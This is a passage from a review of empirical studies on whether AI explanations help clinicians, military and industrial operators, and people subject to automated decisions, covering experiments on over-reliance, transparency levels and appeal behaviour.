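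Interviews give a better idea of what clinicians would do with explanations. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. The researchers showed them a prototype that predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient will deteriorate. For each patient, the prototype gave two explanations from different methods, each listing the three most important factors. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the second method did not list that sign.

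The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the alert was accurate. They would go to the bedside and examine the patient whatever reason the system gave. Several pointed out that doctors often reach the same conclusion from different evidence. The clinicians worried more about false alarms, because staff would learn to ignore the system.

The clinicians' tolerance of conflicting explanations is understandable for this kind of alert, because the next step is the same under either explanation. They might be less tolerant if a system recommended a drug, since a wrong reason could lead to a wrong treatment. The researchers also chose only cases where the prediction was correct, so the interviews do not show how clinicians would respond if conflicting explanations were a sign that the alert was wrong.

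Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians are new to a system and matter less once it has proved reliable. This is plausible, and participants also expected junior staff to need explanations more than senior staff. But the conclusion is a prediction, because none of the participants' existing decision-support tools used AI and the researchers interviewed each person only once.

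Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, watched 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina use a prototype and interviewed them afterwards. The staff included doctors, pharmacists, nurses and social workers. The prototype showed the risk that a patient's treatment would stop controlling the virus and the features that contributed to that risk. The researchers used three example patients and set the risk levels themselves, so participants were not responding to live predictions.

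One participant said she would probably open the explanation only if the AI's estimate differed from her own. Others wanted more detail on how the system calculated the patient's risk, or complained that they couldn't tell when it had recorded a piece of information. For example, a note about injecting drugs might have been years old, and a graph's horizontal axis numbered the patient's visits without giving dates. Usability tests like those that device manufacturers run would find such faults before anyone measured accuracy.

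Participants also noticed that the model left out homelessness, insurance and family support, which they considered when judging whether a patient would keep taking medication. One explained that a homeless patient may have nowhere to receive it. An explanation that lists only the model's inputs can describe the model perfectly without showing that the most important fact about a patient is missing.

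Many clinicians cared less about the risk score than about what to do next. One doctor already knew from a patient's viral load that the patient was at risk, and wanted "something to intervene on". He imagined the system attributing part of the risk to homelessness, so that he could ask a social worker to find the patient housing. This is a sensible use of the information, but the team would need separate evidence that the intervention works. A feature attribution shows how much homelessness contributed to the model's score, which may differ from how much housing would reduce the patient's risk. For instance, homelessness might raise the score partly because it often accompanies missed appointments that have other causes.

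Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at an online clinic in Denmark for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*. The AI used patients' questionnaires to predict which of four treatments, such as those for depression or panic disorder, would suit each patient. The psychologists first worked out what the system was doing, then considered what could go wrong, and only then decided whether to rely on it and for what.

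The clinicians valued plots of the model's uncertainty and lists of evidence for and against each prediction, because they were used to weighing cases that way. They also found scores easier to understand when they resembled those of familiar questionnaires. They trusted the system only for low-risk uses, such as screening patients before an interview, and only with safeguards such as a separate warning of suicide risk. They also asked for continuing evidence of how well the system performed, which an explanation of a single prediction cannot provide.

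### Why clinicians want explanations that do not improve accuracy

The interviews and experiments are easier to reconcile if clinicians want explanations for several purposes and experiments usually measure only one. A doctor may want an explanation to help her talk to the patient, teach a junior colleague, decide whether to adopt the system or choose an intervention. Jabbour and others' trial would have missed all of these benefits unless the explanation also changed the diagnosis.

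Averages can also hide help that clinicians need only occasionally. Suppose a doctor disagrees with the AI in 10 percent of cases, and an explanation raises her accuracy in those cases from 50 to 70 percent. She would be right to value it, but her overall accuracy would rise by only 2 percentage points. The Jabbour trial, with 457 participants, could not reliably detect an effect that small on errors from a biased model. Researchers who want to test what the HIV clinician described should select cases of disagreement and report the results for those cases separately.

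Clinicians may overestimate how much explanations help them. In one of the studies Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 27 ophthalmologists often believed they understood six kinds of AI output better than they did. The reviewers also cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. In the study by He and colleagues, explanations made clinicians more confident, but the further improvement in their doses could have been due to chance. Clinicians who feel surer after reading an explanation will naturally recommend it, whether or not their decisions have improved.

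Some people who ask for explanations may want evidence that the system works. The intensive-care staff cared most about accurate alerts, and the Danish psychologists wanted performance data. A hospital could meet part of this demand by publishing the system's error rates for the hospital's own patients, including the groups for which the system performs badly. This would also help expose bias, which the image explanations in the Jabbour trial failed to do, because a consistent bias is easier to find across hundreds of patients than in one patient's radiograph.

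Interviews can reveal needs that experiments with prepared cases miss. Participants in these experiments normally all get the same tidy file, have no other patients waiting, and don't have to carry out their decisions. In interviews, Rahman and colleagues' participants described alarm fatigue and arguments between clinical teams in which a number on a screen might count for more than a nurse's intuition. Measures of diagnostic accuracy would capture neither problem. But interviews cannot establish that meeting these needs would improve care.

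### What researchers have measured in live care

Ud Din and colleagues found that only four of their 51 studies had tested explained AI in the clinic on real or nearly real patients. In one, set in an emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with heat maps while they read chest X-rays during routine COVID-19 care. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They may have reached the same conclusions unaided or ignored the system. Because they received the heat maps and predictions together, the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

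Another of the four, at three centres, reported significantly better diagnoses. In a study of ultrasound scans in pregnancy, 46 clinicians at six hospitals rated explanations that outlined parts of the anatomy as useful in 72.4 percent of cases. These ratings do not show whether mothers or babies were better off.

The reviewers found no study that measured how explanations affected patients. None followed clinicians for long enough to show whether they learned when to trust the AI, stopped reading the explanations or lost some of their own skill. The insulin system has been in use at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai since December 2022, but He and colleagues' comparison of doses used old records and an expert panel, so it does not show whether explanations lead to better control of patients' blood glucose.

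## Simulations and trials with defence and industrial operators

A test of explanations for defence or industrial operators has to impose the deadline they face at work, because they can't use an explanation they don't have time to read. An inspector on a production line may have ten seconds for each product, whereas a radiologist who is unsure about a film can look again or ask a colleague. A missile-defence operator has only until the missile comes too close. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army report, describes an arrangement in which the operator can override the system until a critical time limit, after which the defences act automatically.

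Military operators also face an enemy who wants to deceive their systems. If he learns from the explanations which signals a system relies on, he can fake or hide those signals, and the explanation the operator sees may still look normal. Evaluators can test for this by showing the explanations to a mock attacker, then measuring whether they help him deceive the system more often and whether operators notice.

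Failures in these settings are often rare, and operators may watch a system for hours before one happens. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. Rare failures are also hard to study, because if a system errs once in 1,000 cases, a test with 200 ordinary cases has an 82 percent chance of containing no errors. Researchers therefore plant errors, and in the defence experiments below that report an error rate, the AI is wrong in 25 to 38 percent of cases. People who meet an error every few minutes have good reason to keep checking, so explanations may help them more in these experiments than in routine work.

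Armed forces and plant owners rarely release real data, and few people are qualified to do the work. Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments on how much operators should see of an automated system's workings, about half of them on military tasks. Twelve used non-experts, typically students or local residents. Only four used experts (nuclear plant operators, airline pilots and car drivers), so none of the military experiments is known to have used serving operators.

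### What each level of information added

Most of the military experiments concern agent transparency, which means showing the operator what a software agent is doing and why. Many follow a model that Chen and others at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. The first level shows the operator the agent's plan. The second adds the agent's reasons, and the third adds the agent's predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

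*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) compared the levels in a simulated base defence. Participants directed unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a fallback. The recommended plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because the agent had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intent, that participants received in messages. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, reports the acceptance and rejection rates used to derive the last row of the table.

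| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons, predictions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommended plan when it was right | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected it when it was wrong | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Right decisions overall | 68% | about 80% | 86% |

Someone who always followed the agent would have been right 62.5 percent of the time. With the plan alone, participants accepted 76 percent of right plans and 45 percent of wrong ones, a gap of 31 percentage points. With all the information, the gap was 70 points. Unlike the highlighted words in the hotel-review experiments, the extra information clearly helped people tell good advice from bad. The reasons helped them accept right plans and reject wrong ones, whereas the predictions and uncertainty mainly helped them reject wrong ones. Response time and workload did not increase, although earlier research had found that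 transparency increased both.

But the conditions favoured the explanations. Participants had messages containing information the agent had overlooked, so they could compare its reasons with the messages and see what was missing. The information about the agent's reasoning was also always accurate, as Bhaskara notes. If a faulty sensor had misreported a boat's speed, the displayed reasons would have repeated the mistake, and the messages might not have exposed it.

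Because each level included the ones below it, the experiment could not separate the effect of predictions from that of uncertainty information, but a follow-up by Stowers and others did. Barnes and colleagues report that uncertainty information improved decisions, most clearly by helping people reject wrong plans. Bhaskara is more cautious because the published account did not give the statistics needed to judge the differences. Participants also rated the version with uncertainty the least usable.

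More information did not always help. In a simulated convoy, an agent recommended changes of route. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When the display also stated how old the report was, the improvement disappeared. Participants had no rule for weighing the report's age, although it was relevant to whether the fog was still there. Bhaskara suggests that too much information can encourage complacency. In another experiment, people monitoring a robotic squad member understood and anticipated its behaviour better when they saw its reasons and predictions, but adding information about uncertainty did not further improve their situation awareness.

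### Better judgement or more agreement

Later experiments in Australia used a similar task with many more decisions per person. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions. A decision aid recommended one of two vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller display also showed how the aid had reached its figures, for example by allowing for conditions along the route. With the fuller display, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

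Some participants also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which made no overall difference. When its confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. This qualifies the suggestion that a confidence score can replace an explanation, because participants could use the score to judge when to be suspicious but not to work out what to check.

The evidence that explanations help people catch errors is less clear. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in two of the group's earlier experiments, the gain came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice, and people became more inclined to agree with the aid. In an experiment by Bhaskara and others, transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports faster and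 more accurate decisions with the fuller of two displays, but no overall difference in how often people rejected wrong advice. The fuller display did help them reject it when the researchers had told them the aid was less reliable, but not when they had been told it was highly reliable. A system that rarely fails is like the aid described as highly reliable, so its manufacturer should not expect explanations to keep operators alert.

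People may also treat an explanation as a substitute for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could pay a small penalty to check an automated aid's advice with a calculator. Those who saw more of the aid's reasoning checked less often and were neither more nor less accurate. This saved them money, but the benefit depends on the displayed reasoning being sound.

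In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, letting operators choose how much information to see did not make their decisions more accurate than when the researchers fixed the display. Participants asked for the fuller display on 41 percent of missions, more often on those they found difficult. The fuller display made decisions faster in this experiment but not more accurate, although a combined analysis of the research group's studies favoured it for both speed and accuracy.

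In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the extra information from the recommendation. The information improved decisions only when it accompanied a recommendation, although they had expected it to help most when people had to choose a vehicle without one. People even seemed to study the information more closely when they had no recommendation. It may therefore help by letting people judge a specific recommendation, which would make it less useful to an operator monitoring a system that recommends nothing.

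### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems for analysing data or controlling autonomous machines, and tested how people performed with and without explanations. They also measured people's satisfaction, trust and understanding of the system, which helped establish the practice of measuring several steps between an explanation and a decision.

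In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning and others reported that the later evaluations involved more than 12,000 participants. Most took part without supervision, for example as online workers, so this is not evidence about military operators, although the sponsor was military. Participants preferred systems with explanations. But explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations appeared to help more when the AI was wrong.

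These conclusions come from different experiments on different tasks and do not give an average effect. The last one is also hard to reconcile with later trials in which explanations did little to help people catch errors. A likely reason is that in some of the programme's tasks people had to find out how a system worked, and an explanation of its errors directly helps with that.

### Drone alerts and confident mistakes

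The drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is more relevant to the problem of an adversary, because its alerts concerned possible cyberattacks. But the participants were not necessarily drone operators, and they reviewed the alerts after the event, so the experiment does not show what serving operators would do during an attack.

Both the dashboard and the conversational interface offered attributions, counterfactuals, charts of how each signal generally affected the AI's output, and a tool for changing a value and seeing the new result. In the conversational version, a language model selected which of these to use and summarised the results in words. The researchers mixed high-confidence and low-confidence outputs, some right and some wrong, so that participants could not simply trust the high-confidence ones. An attacker who had learned to fool the system might produce the same mixture.

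Anyone who always followed the AI would have been right on 70 percent of the alerts. People who saw only its verdict did worse than that, and people with either form of explanation did slightly better.

But explanations also made people give up more of their own correct answers, especially in the conversational version. It is uncertain how much worse that version was than the dashboard, because Nguyen and colleagues tested for differences across all three groups but did not compare these two directly. The 18-point difference in relative self-reliance between them has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −7 to 43. The evidence that conversation led to more over-reliance than the bare verdict is much stronger than the evidence that it was worse than the dashboard.

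The researchers suggest that when the AI's confidence is low, people should have to check its claim against a chart before they confirm it. In their experiment, this rule would have missed the alerts that were confidently wrong. If an attacker can produce confident errors, it would be safer to require the check for a random sample of alerts, or for all alerts with serious consequences.

### Legal review of weapons

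Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention explanations, but an operator's understanding matters when lawful use depends on the operator, for example if she is supposed to notice that the software has marked an ambulance as a military vehicle. Reviewers then need evidence that trained operators notice such errors with the display and the time they will have in the field.

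The United States is not a party to the protocol but has its own rules. Its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which Barnes and colleagues quote, required the interface to "be readily understandable to trained operators", give traceable feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface could have met these requirements without showing why the weapon selected a target. The Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, so an evaluator should work from the current text.

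A review team can test these requirements by putting trained operators in a simulator, cutting the communications link or having the software select a protected vehicle, and asking the operators what the system will do next. The team can then record whether they stop the system in time, with and without the explanation. The trial needs more participants than most usability tests. Even if all 60 operators in a trial succeed, the true failure rate could still be up to about 5 percent, which may be too high when a failure kills civilians.

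Most public evidence on software that suggests military targets comes from journalism and official statements. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The military disputed the account and said analysts had to verify targets independently. No published experiment appears to have tested serving targeting staff with and without explanations, so nobody outside the armed forces can tell whether an explanation would have changed such a check.

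*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes a related laboratory task, in which people had to work out which ship was hostile and what it was doing. Adding the automation's reasoning to its advice did not make them more accurate, although their response times showed that they had processed the reasoning. Once they had picked out the right ship, they identified its behaviour correctly 93 percent of the time, which left little room for the reasoning to help. The researchers also suggest that keeping track of the ships' past movements may have left people too little working memory for the reasoning.

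### Factory inspectors and radiologists

The strongest result for industry comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) recruited all the available workers on one shift, who averaged almost 14 years' experience. After exclusions, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects such as a missing component. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

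The researchers ran a similar experiment online with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defects or lesions people found and the share of normal images they correctly passed.

| | Factory: score only | Factory: score and heat map | Radiology: score only | Radiology: score and heat map |
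|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Average time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

The gain in the factory was 7.7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 12. This is roughly one standard deviation, compared with an average of 0.09 standard deviations in Haag's meta-analysis. The workers were inspectors doing a copy of their usual task, and the comparison group saw the same score, so the heat map was the only planned difference between the groups. The heat map did not slow the inspectors down, and nearly three quarters of those who had it did better than the AI alone, whose balanced accuracy was 95.6 percent.

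Senoner and colleagues say that the heat maps helped workers both to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Both differences were statistically significant, but almost all the extra correct decisions came from following correct advice. The reported rates imply that the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 images. Workers caught an average of 4.3 of these errors without the heat map and 4.8 with it, a gain of about half a decision per worker. They wrongly overruled about 13 correct outputs without it and 3 with it, a gain of about ten.

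That is still a valuable improvement. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 boards, 100 of which are defective, and inspectors perform as they did in the experiment. With heat maps, they would find 93 of the defective boards instead of 82, and wrongly reject about 40 good boards instead of 475. But 14 percent of the boards in the experiment were defective, and inspectors may find a smaller share of defects when defects are rarer. The figures are also of little use for predicting what would happen if the AI became less accurate, for instance because of dust on the camera, and many of its errors looked convincing on the heat map.

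With the heat maps, the radiologists raised fewer false alarms but did not find more lesions. They also overruled the AI's errors slightly less often, although the paper reports no test of that difference and the AI was again wrong on only five images. This looks like the familiar pattern of greater agreement with the AI. The greater agreement helped on balance because the radiologists had been rejecting more than a quarter of the AI's correct outputs.

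The heat maps may have helped inspectors more than people reading lung images because inspectors could check them more easily, which would fit the verifiability argument. A worker can compare a highlighted spot on a circuit board with the same spot on a faultless board and see that a component is missing. A highlighted shadow on a lung may be a lesion, a blood vessel or nothing, and there is no faultless image of the same patient for comparison. Online workers with no experience of the factory also gained 6.3 points from the heat maps on the circuit-board task, which suggests that checking a marked spot took little expertise.

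However, the two experiments differed in other ways, including the accuracy of the AI and the setting. Neither included a placebo, such as a heat map that marked random places. The factory's heat maps showed workers where a defect might be, and an ordinary arrow might have helped as much. The experiment therefore does not establish that workers benefited from understanding the AI, though this does not matter if the only goal is fewer defective boards.

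### Control rooms and cockpits

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The participants were licensed operators, so the experiments are unusually relevant to industry.

In two experiments, operators had displays that showed the automation's activity beside the components it controlled, as well as more detailed displays and spoken messages. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators found the work less demanding, responded faster to faults and detected more deviations. Their ratings of their own situation awareness improved when the messages gave both the failure and its cause, but not when they gave only the failure.

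In the third experiment, a single automated agent started up the whole plant, and two separate displays showed its past and current activities. Operators achieved no more with these displays than without them, detected fewer deviations, and checked system information less often. They may have watched the agent's account of its progress instead of the plant. The difference between the experiments suggests placing the explanation beside the pump or valve it concerns, so that the operator sees both at once. However, the automation also controlled much more of the plant in the third experiment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of placement.

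Pilots have also tended to use a signal without checking it. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots received advice about ice on the aircraft. Those who saw the system's confidence for each case over-relied on the advice less than those who knew only the system's overall reliability. But many rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

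### Whether time pressure removes the benefit

The factory experiment shows that people can benefit from an explanation in about five seconds. Workers had about ten seconds per image and used half of that on average, so the deadline was not very tight. Senoner and colleagues excluded six people who did not finish in time, but including them did not change the conclusion.

A tighter time limit makes people worse at catching errors. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated aid's advice about unmanned vehicles. Participants detected fewer of the aid's mistakes when they had 12 seconds. Fuller explanations still made their use of the advice more accurate overall, but, as in some other experiments, most of the gain came from accepting correct advice.

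How well an explanation protects against errors probably depends on whether the operator has time to check the advice. Looking at one spot on a circuit board takes a second or two. Comparing a plan's fuel use, speed and route with the commander's intent takes much longer, and an operator who runs out of time can only accept the advice or reject it on instinct. If the aid is usually right, she will tend to accept its advice, and her average accuracy may still look good. Time pressure can therefore stop an explanation from protecting against errors even though it still appears to help.

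None of these experiments varied both the time limit and how easy the explanation was to check. Siemens could do so by giving inspectors three or ten seconds per board, with either a heat map or a written explanation that names the suspect component. The experiment would need far more than five AI errors to show which version helps inspectors catch them, and in some sessions errors should be as rare as they are on the production line.

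## Studies of people subject to AI decisions

An evaluator can count how many of a circuit-board inspector's thousands of decisions were right, but a woman whose bank refuses her a loan faces a single decision that someone else has already made. Helping her estimate the AI's accuracy would do little for her. She wants to understand why the bank refused, and to notice if it has blamed her for someone else's unpaid bill. She may want to know what to change before she applies again, or whether an appeal is worth the trouble. She may also care that the bank treats her as someone who is owed reasons.

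An explanation can help people spot mistakes in a decision without helping them plan what to change. Maxwell and Bertrand reproduce a sample American credit refusal with four reasons: too few bank references, the applicant's occupation, too little experience with credit, and the number of recent enquiries about her credit record. An applicant who has been repaying loans for twenty years would see that the third reason must be a mistake. But the letter is little use for planning, because it doesn't give the number of enquiries that would be few enough, and hardly anyone will change occupation to get a loan.

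*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that public agencies could use AI to write individual refusal letters that state what evidence the person would need to succeed on appeal. The letters would help people decide whether to appeal, and would cost less than letters written by officials. The agency would still have to check that the evidence named in each letter would change the decision.

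### Planning and speaking for oneself

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanations because they need them for informed self-advocacy. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes her argument as follows. People need to know the rules that institutions set so that they can plan how to pursue their goals. After a decision, they need to know how the institution applied the rules to them, so that they can point out a mistake or unfair treatment. Someone refused by a model that nobody can explain can do neither. On this view, she has lost something even if the refusal was correct, because people should be able to influence decisions about their own lives as well as receive the right ones.

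The main objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they work, and that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one could leave diseases undiagnosed. Patients might reasonably give up an explanation to get a correct diagnosis.

Buijsman replies that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions, even if outcomes are all that count. Staff may follow the model when it is wrong, and mistakes last longer when nobody can challenge the reasoning behind them. Suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 applicants and an explainable one wrongly refuses 80. If none of the opaque model's refusals are overturned, the explainable model leaves fewer people wrongly refused once more than 30 of its 80 (37.5 percent) succeed in challenging the decision. Whether that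 many would succeed is an empirical question. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque model still produces better outcomes once these effects are counted, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

Another way to respond to Vredenburgh is to publish general information about a system, such as its purpose, error rates and biases. This would let people object to its use, but Buijsman points out that it would not help them challenge an individual decision. An applicant who learns that the model is right about 94 percent of people like her still cannot tell whether she is among the other 6 percent.

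He proposes that organisations explain the decision instead of the AI, and use opaque AI only in roles where a human can give reasons for the final decision without referring to the AI. For example, software might find missing documents while a caseworker decides whether the applicant qualifies. This works only if the caseworker decided for the reasons she gives, rather than finding them after accepting an AI recommendation.

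### What people understand and act on

In 2022, Warren, Keane and Byrne tested whether counterfactual explanations help lay people understand a simple AI system that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Their 127 volunteers predicted the system's decisions more accurately after seeing counterfactuals than after seeing descriptions that explained nothing. Causal explanations, which named the factors responsible, improved accuracy just as much, but people were more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. A company that chose between the two by customer satisfaction would therefore pick counterfactuals, even though they didn't help people understand the system better.

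People also understood explanations about categories more easily than ones about quantities. This is a problem for lenders, whose decisions often depend on quantities such as income and debt.

In another 2022 experiment, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer had novices play a game in which they chose food for a pack of aliens and then saw a counterfactual, a different choice that would have given a better result. Players did better when the suggested choice was as close as possible to their own than when the software also required it to resemble typical data. A survey after the game found no difference in how the two groups rated their experience. The experiment shows that people can learn from counterfactuals when they can try again immediately. A loan applicant may understand a counterfactual but find it harder to act on, because she may have to wait a year to try again and can't change her income as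 easily as a player changes the aliens' food.

She may also get bad advice from a counterfactual that is true of the model. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera pointed out in 2021 that changing one input in real life often changes others. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's salary to five times her savings and requires a total of €225,000. She earns €75,000 and has saved €25,000, which gives her €200,000. The counterfactual that changes only her salary tells her to earn €25,000 more. But if she saves 30 percent of any extra salary, a rise of €10,000 also adds €3,000 to her savings within a year, and

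10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = 25,000

so the smaller rise is enough. An applicant who believed the letter might give up on a target she could have reached.

The experiment closest to a real consumer decision comes from Télécom Paris. In 2023, Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell studied automated advice on life insurance, a common way to save in France. European financial rules require advisers to explain a recommendation in terms of the client's characteristics, so that the client can make an informed decision. The researchers built a simplified online adviser that gave explanations either mainly as dialogue-style text or mainly as graphics. The explanations did not improve participants' understanding or their ability to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, compared with no explanation. The dialogue version increased trust, sometimes to the participants' detriment.

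A customer of such an adviser is both operator and affected person, because she decides whether to take the advice and lives with the result. The outcome resembles what happened when people questioned a language model about drone alerts, but here the explanation was a kind the law requires to protect the customer.

Legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) also found technical explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. They saw several explanations of an automated credit decision, including feature attributions and contrasting cases with a different outcome. The study drew on nine valid questionnaires and interviews with six legal professionals. The experts did not agree that any one method complied with the GDPR. They tended to judge compliance by whether an explanation would let people exercise their rights,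 which is close to the Court of Justice's standard in the Austrian credit case.

The study also discusses a conflict of interest between the bank, which chooses the explanation, and the applicant, who may want to use it against the bank. With so few participants, the study can identify problems but not show how common they are. The experts also did not face a refusal of their own. A lawyer may notice missing information that an applicant wouldn't need, and may miss an error that only the applicant could recognise in her own file.

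### The Dublin court experiment

In a 2026 experiment by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 UK adults imagined receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI, according to UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, others an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest no explanation.

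On seven-point scales, confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people told how the AI worked and to 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

The paper behind the press release is probably *Explanation matters*, a 2025 workshop paper on trust and perceived procedural justice in AI-assisted judicial decisions. Professor Brian Barry's staff page at Trinity College Dublin lists it among his work. The postgraduate listings site FindAPhD names Barry and Marius Claudy, whom the press release quotes, as joint supervisors of a project with experiments on the same subject. The project aimed partly to help courts use AI while maintaining public trust and acceptance. This is a legitimate aim for a court, but a litigant who has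 wrongly lost needs a successful appeal more than trust in the court.

The fall in appeals could therefore be good or bad. Suppose a court decides against 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, and half of each group appeals when no explanations are given. If explanations reduce total appeals from 500 to 400, the 100 fewer appeals could be against correct decisions, wrong decisions or a mix of both.

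| | No explanation | Explanation that informs | Explanation that only reassures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals by the 200 who wrongly lost | 100 (50%) | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) |
| Appeals by the 800 who rightly lost | 400 (50%) | 240 (30%) | 360 (45%) |
| Total appeals | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions that nobody appeals | 100 | 40 | 160 |

An informative explanation spares 160 people a hopeless appeal and prompts 60 more to bring a justified one, while a merely reassuring explanation persuades 60 people to accept a wrong decision. A study that gives everyone the same unfavourable decision cannot distinguish these two kinds of explanation, and the press release mentions no comparison between right and wrong decisions. Researchers could make that comparison by putting a recognisable factual error in half the decisions, as in the planted-error test for credit refusals.

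Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the relationship between explanations and trust, more than any other factor. But the researchers varied only the explanation and measured respect afterwards, so people who trusted the court for some other reason may also have felt more respected. The researchers could test this by giving some participants a courteous letter that acknowledges their concerns but contains no information about the AI or the decision. If the letter raised trust as much as the explanations did, courts could gain trust without giving people any information they could use.

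Other studies have also found that people care about how an institution treats them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. The difference shrank when the AI judge gave people a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. A court that wants to appear fair can therefore let people speak as well as explain its decisions, and a hearing may also reveal an error.

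People's ratings also depend on whether the decision went their way. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer found that whether a decision was favourable predicted perceived fairness, trust and acceptance better than any other single factor, including how transparent the AI was. A survey of all loan applicants could therefore produce high ratings just because most of them got the loan. The Dublin researchers avoided this problem by studying only unfavourable decisions.

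*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an experiment in which 181 people explored a display of other people's experiences and predicted views on policy questions. They then considered the process more legitimate, even though all of them encountered decisions that went against their preferences. Greater acceptance may be a fair measure of success in this setting, because someone outvoted on a policy has not necessarily suffered a mistake. But a benefit may be refused because of the wrong person's earnings, and accepting that decision would hurt the applicant.

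Experiments with imagined decisions also don't measure how people respond when they face a real loss. A litigant who may lose her home might read a letter more carefully than an online participant would, or might be too distressed to take it in. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI evaluations in UK justice, found no study of how an AI-assisted process affected the people whose cases went through it.

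### Patients

In most research with patients and the public, researchers ask what they would want. In 2021, Ploug and others had about 1,000 Danish adults choose between hypothetical uses of AI in hospitals. Respondents cared most that a doctor had final responsibility, then that the AI's decision could be explained, and then that the AI had been tested for discrimination.

The same year, van der Veer and others reported on two British citizens' juries totalling 36 people. The jurors heard evidence about systems that were either more accurate or easier to explain. They favoured accuracy for medical decisions, such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. This is compatible with the Danish results, because people can want an explanation and still refuse to give up a better diagnosis for it. The jurors' distinction also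 makes sense, since a patient and her doctor both want the diagnosis to be right, whereas a job applicant may have reason to suspect the employer's motives.

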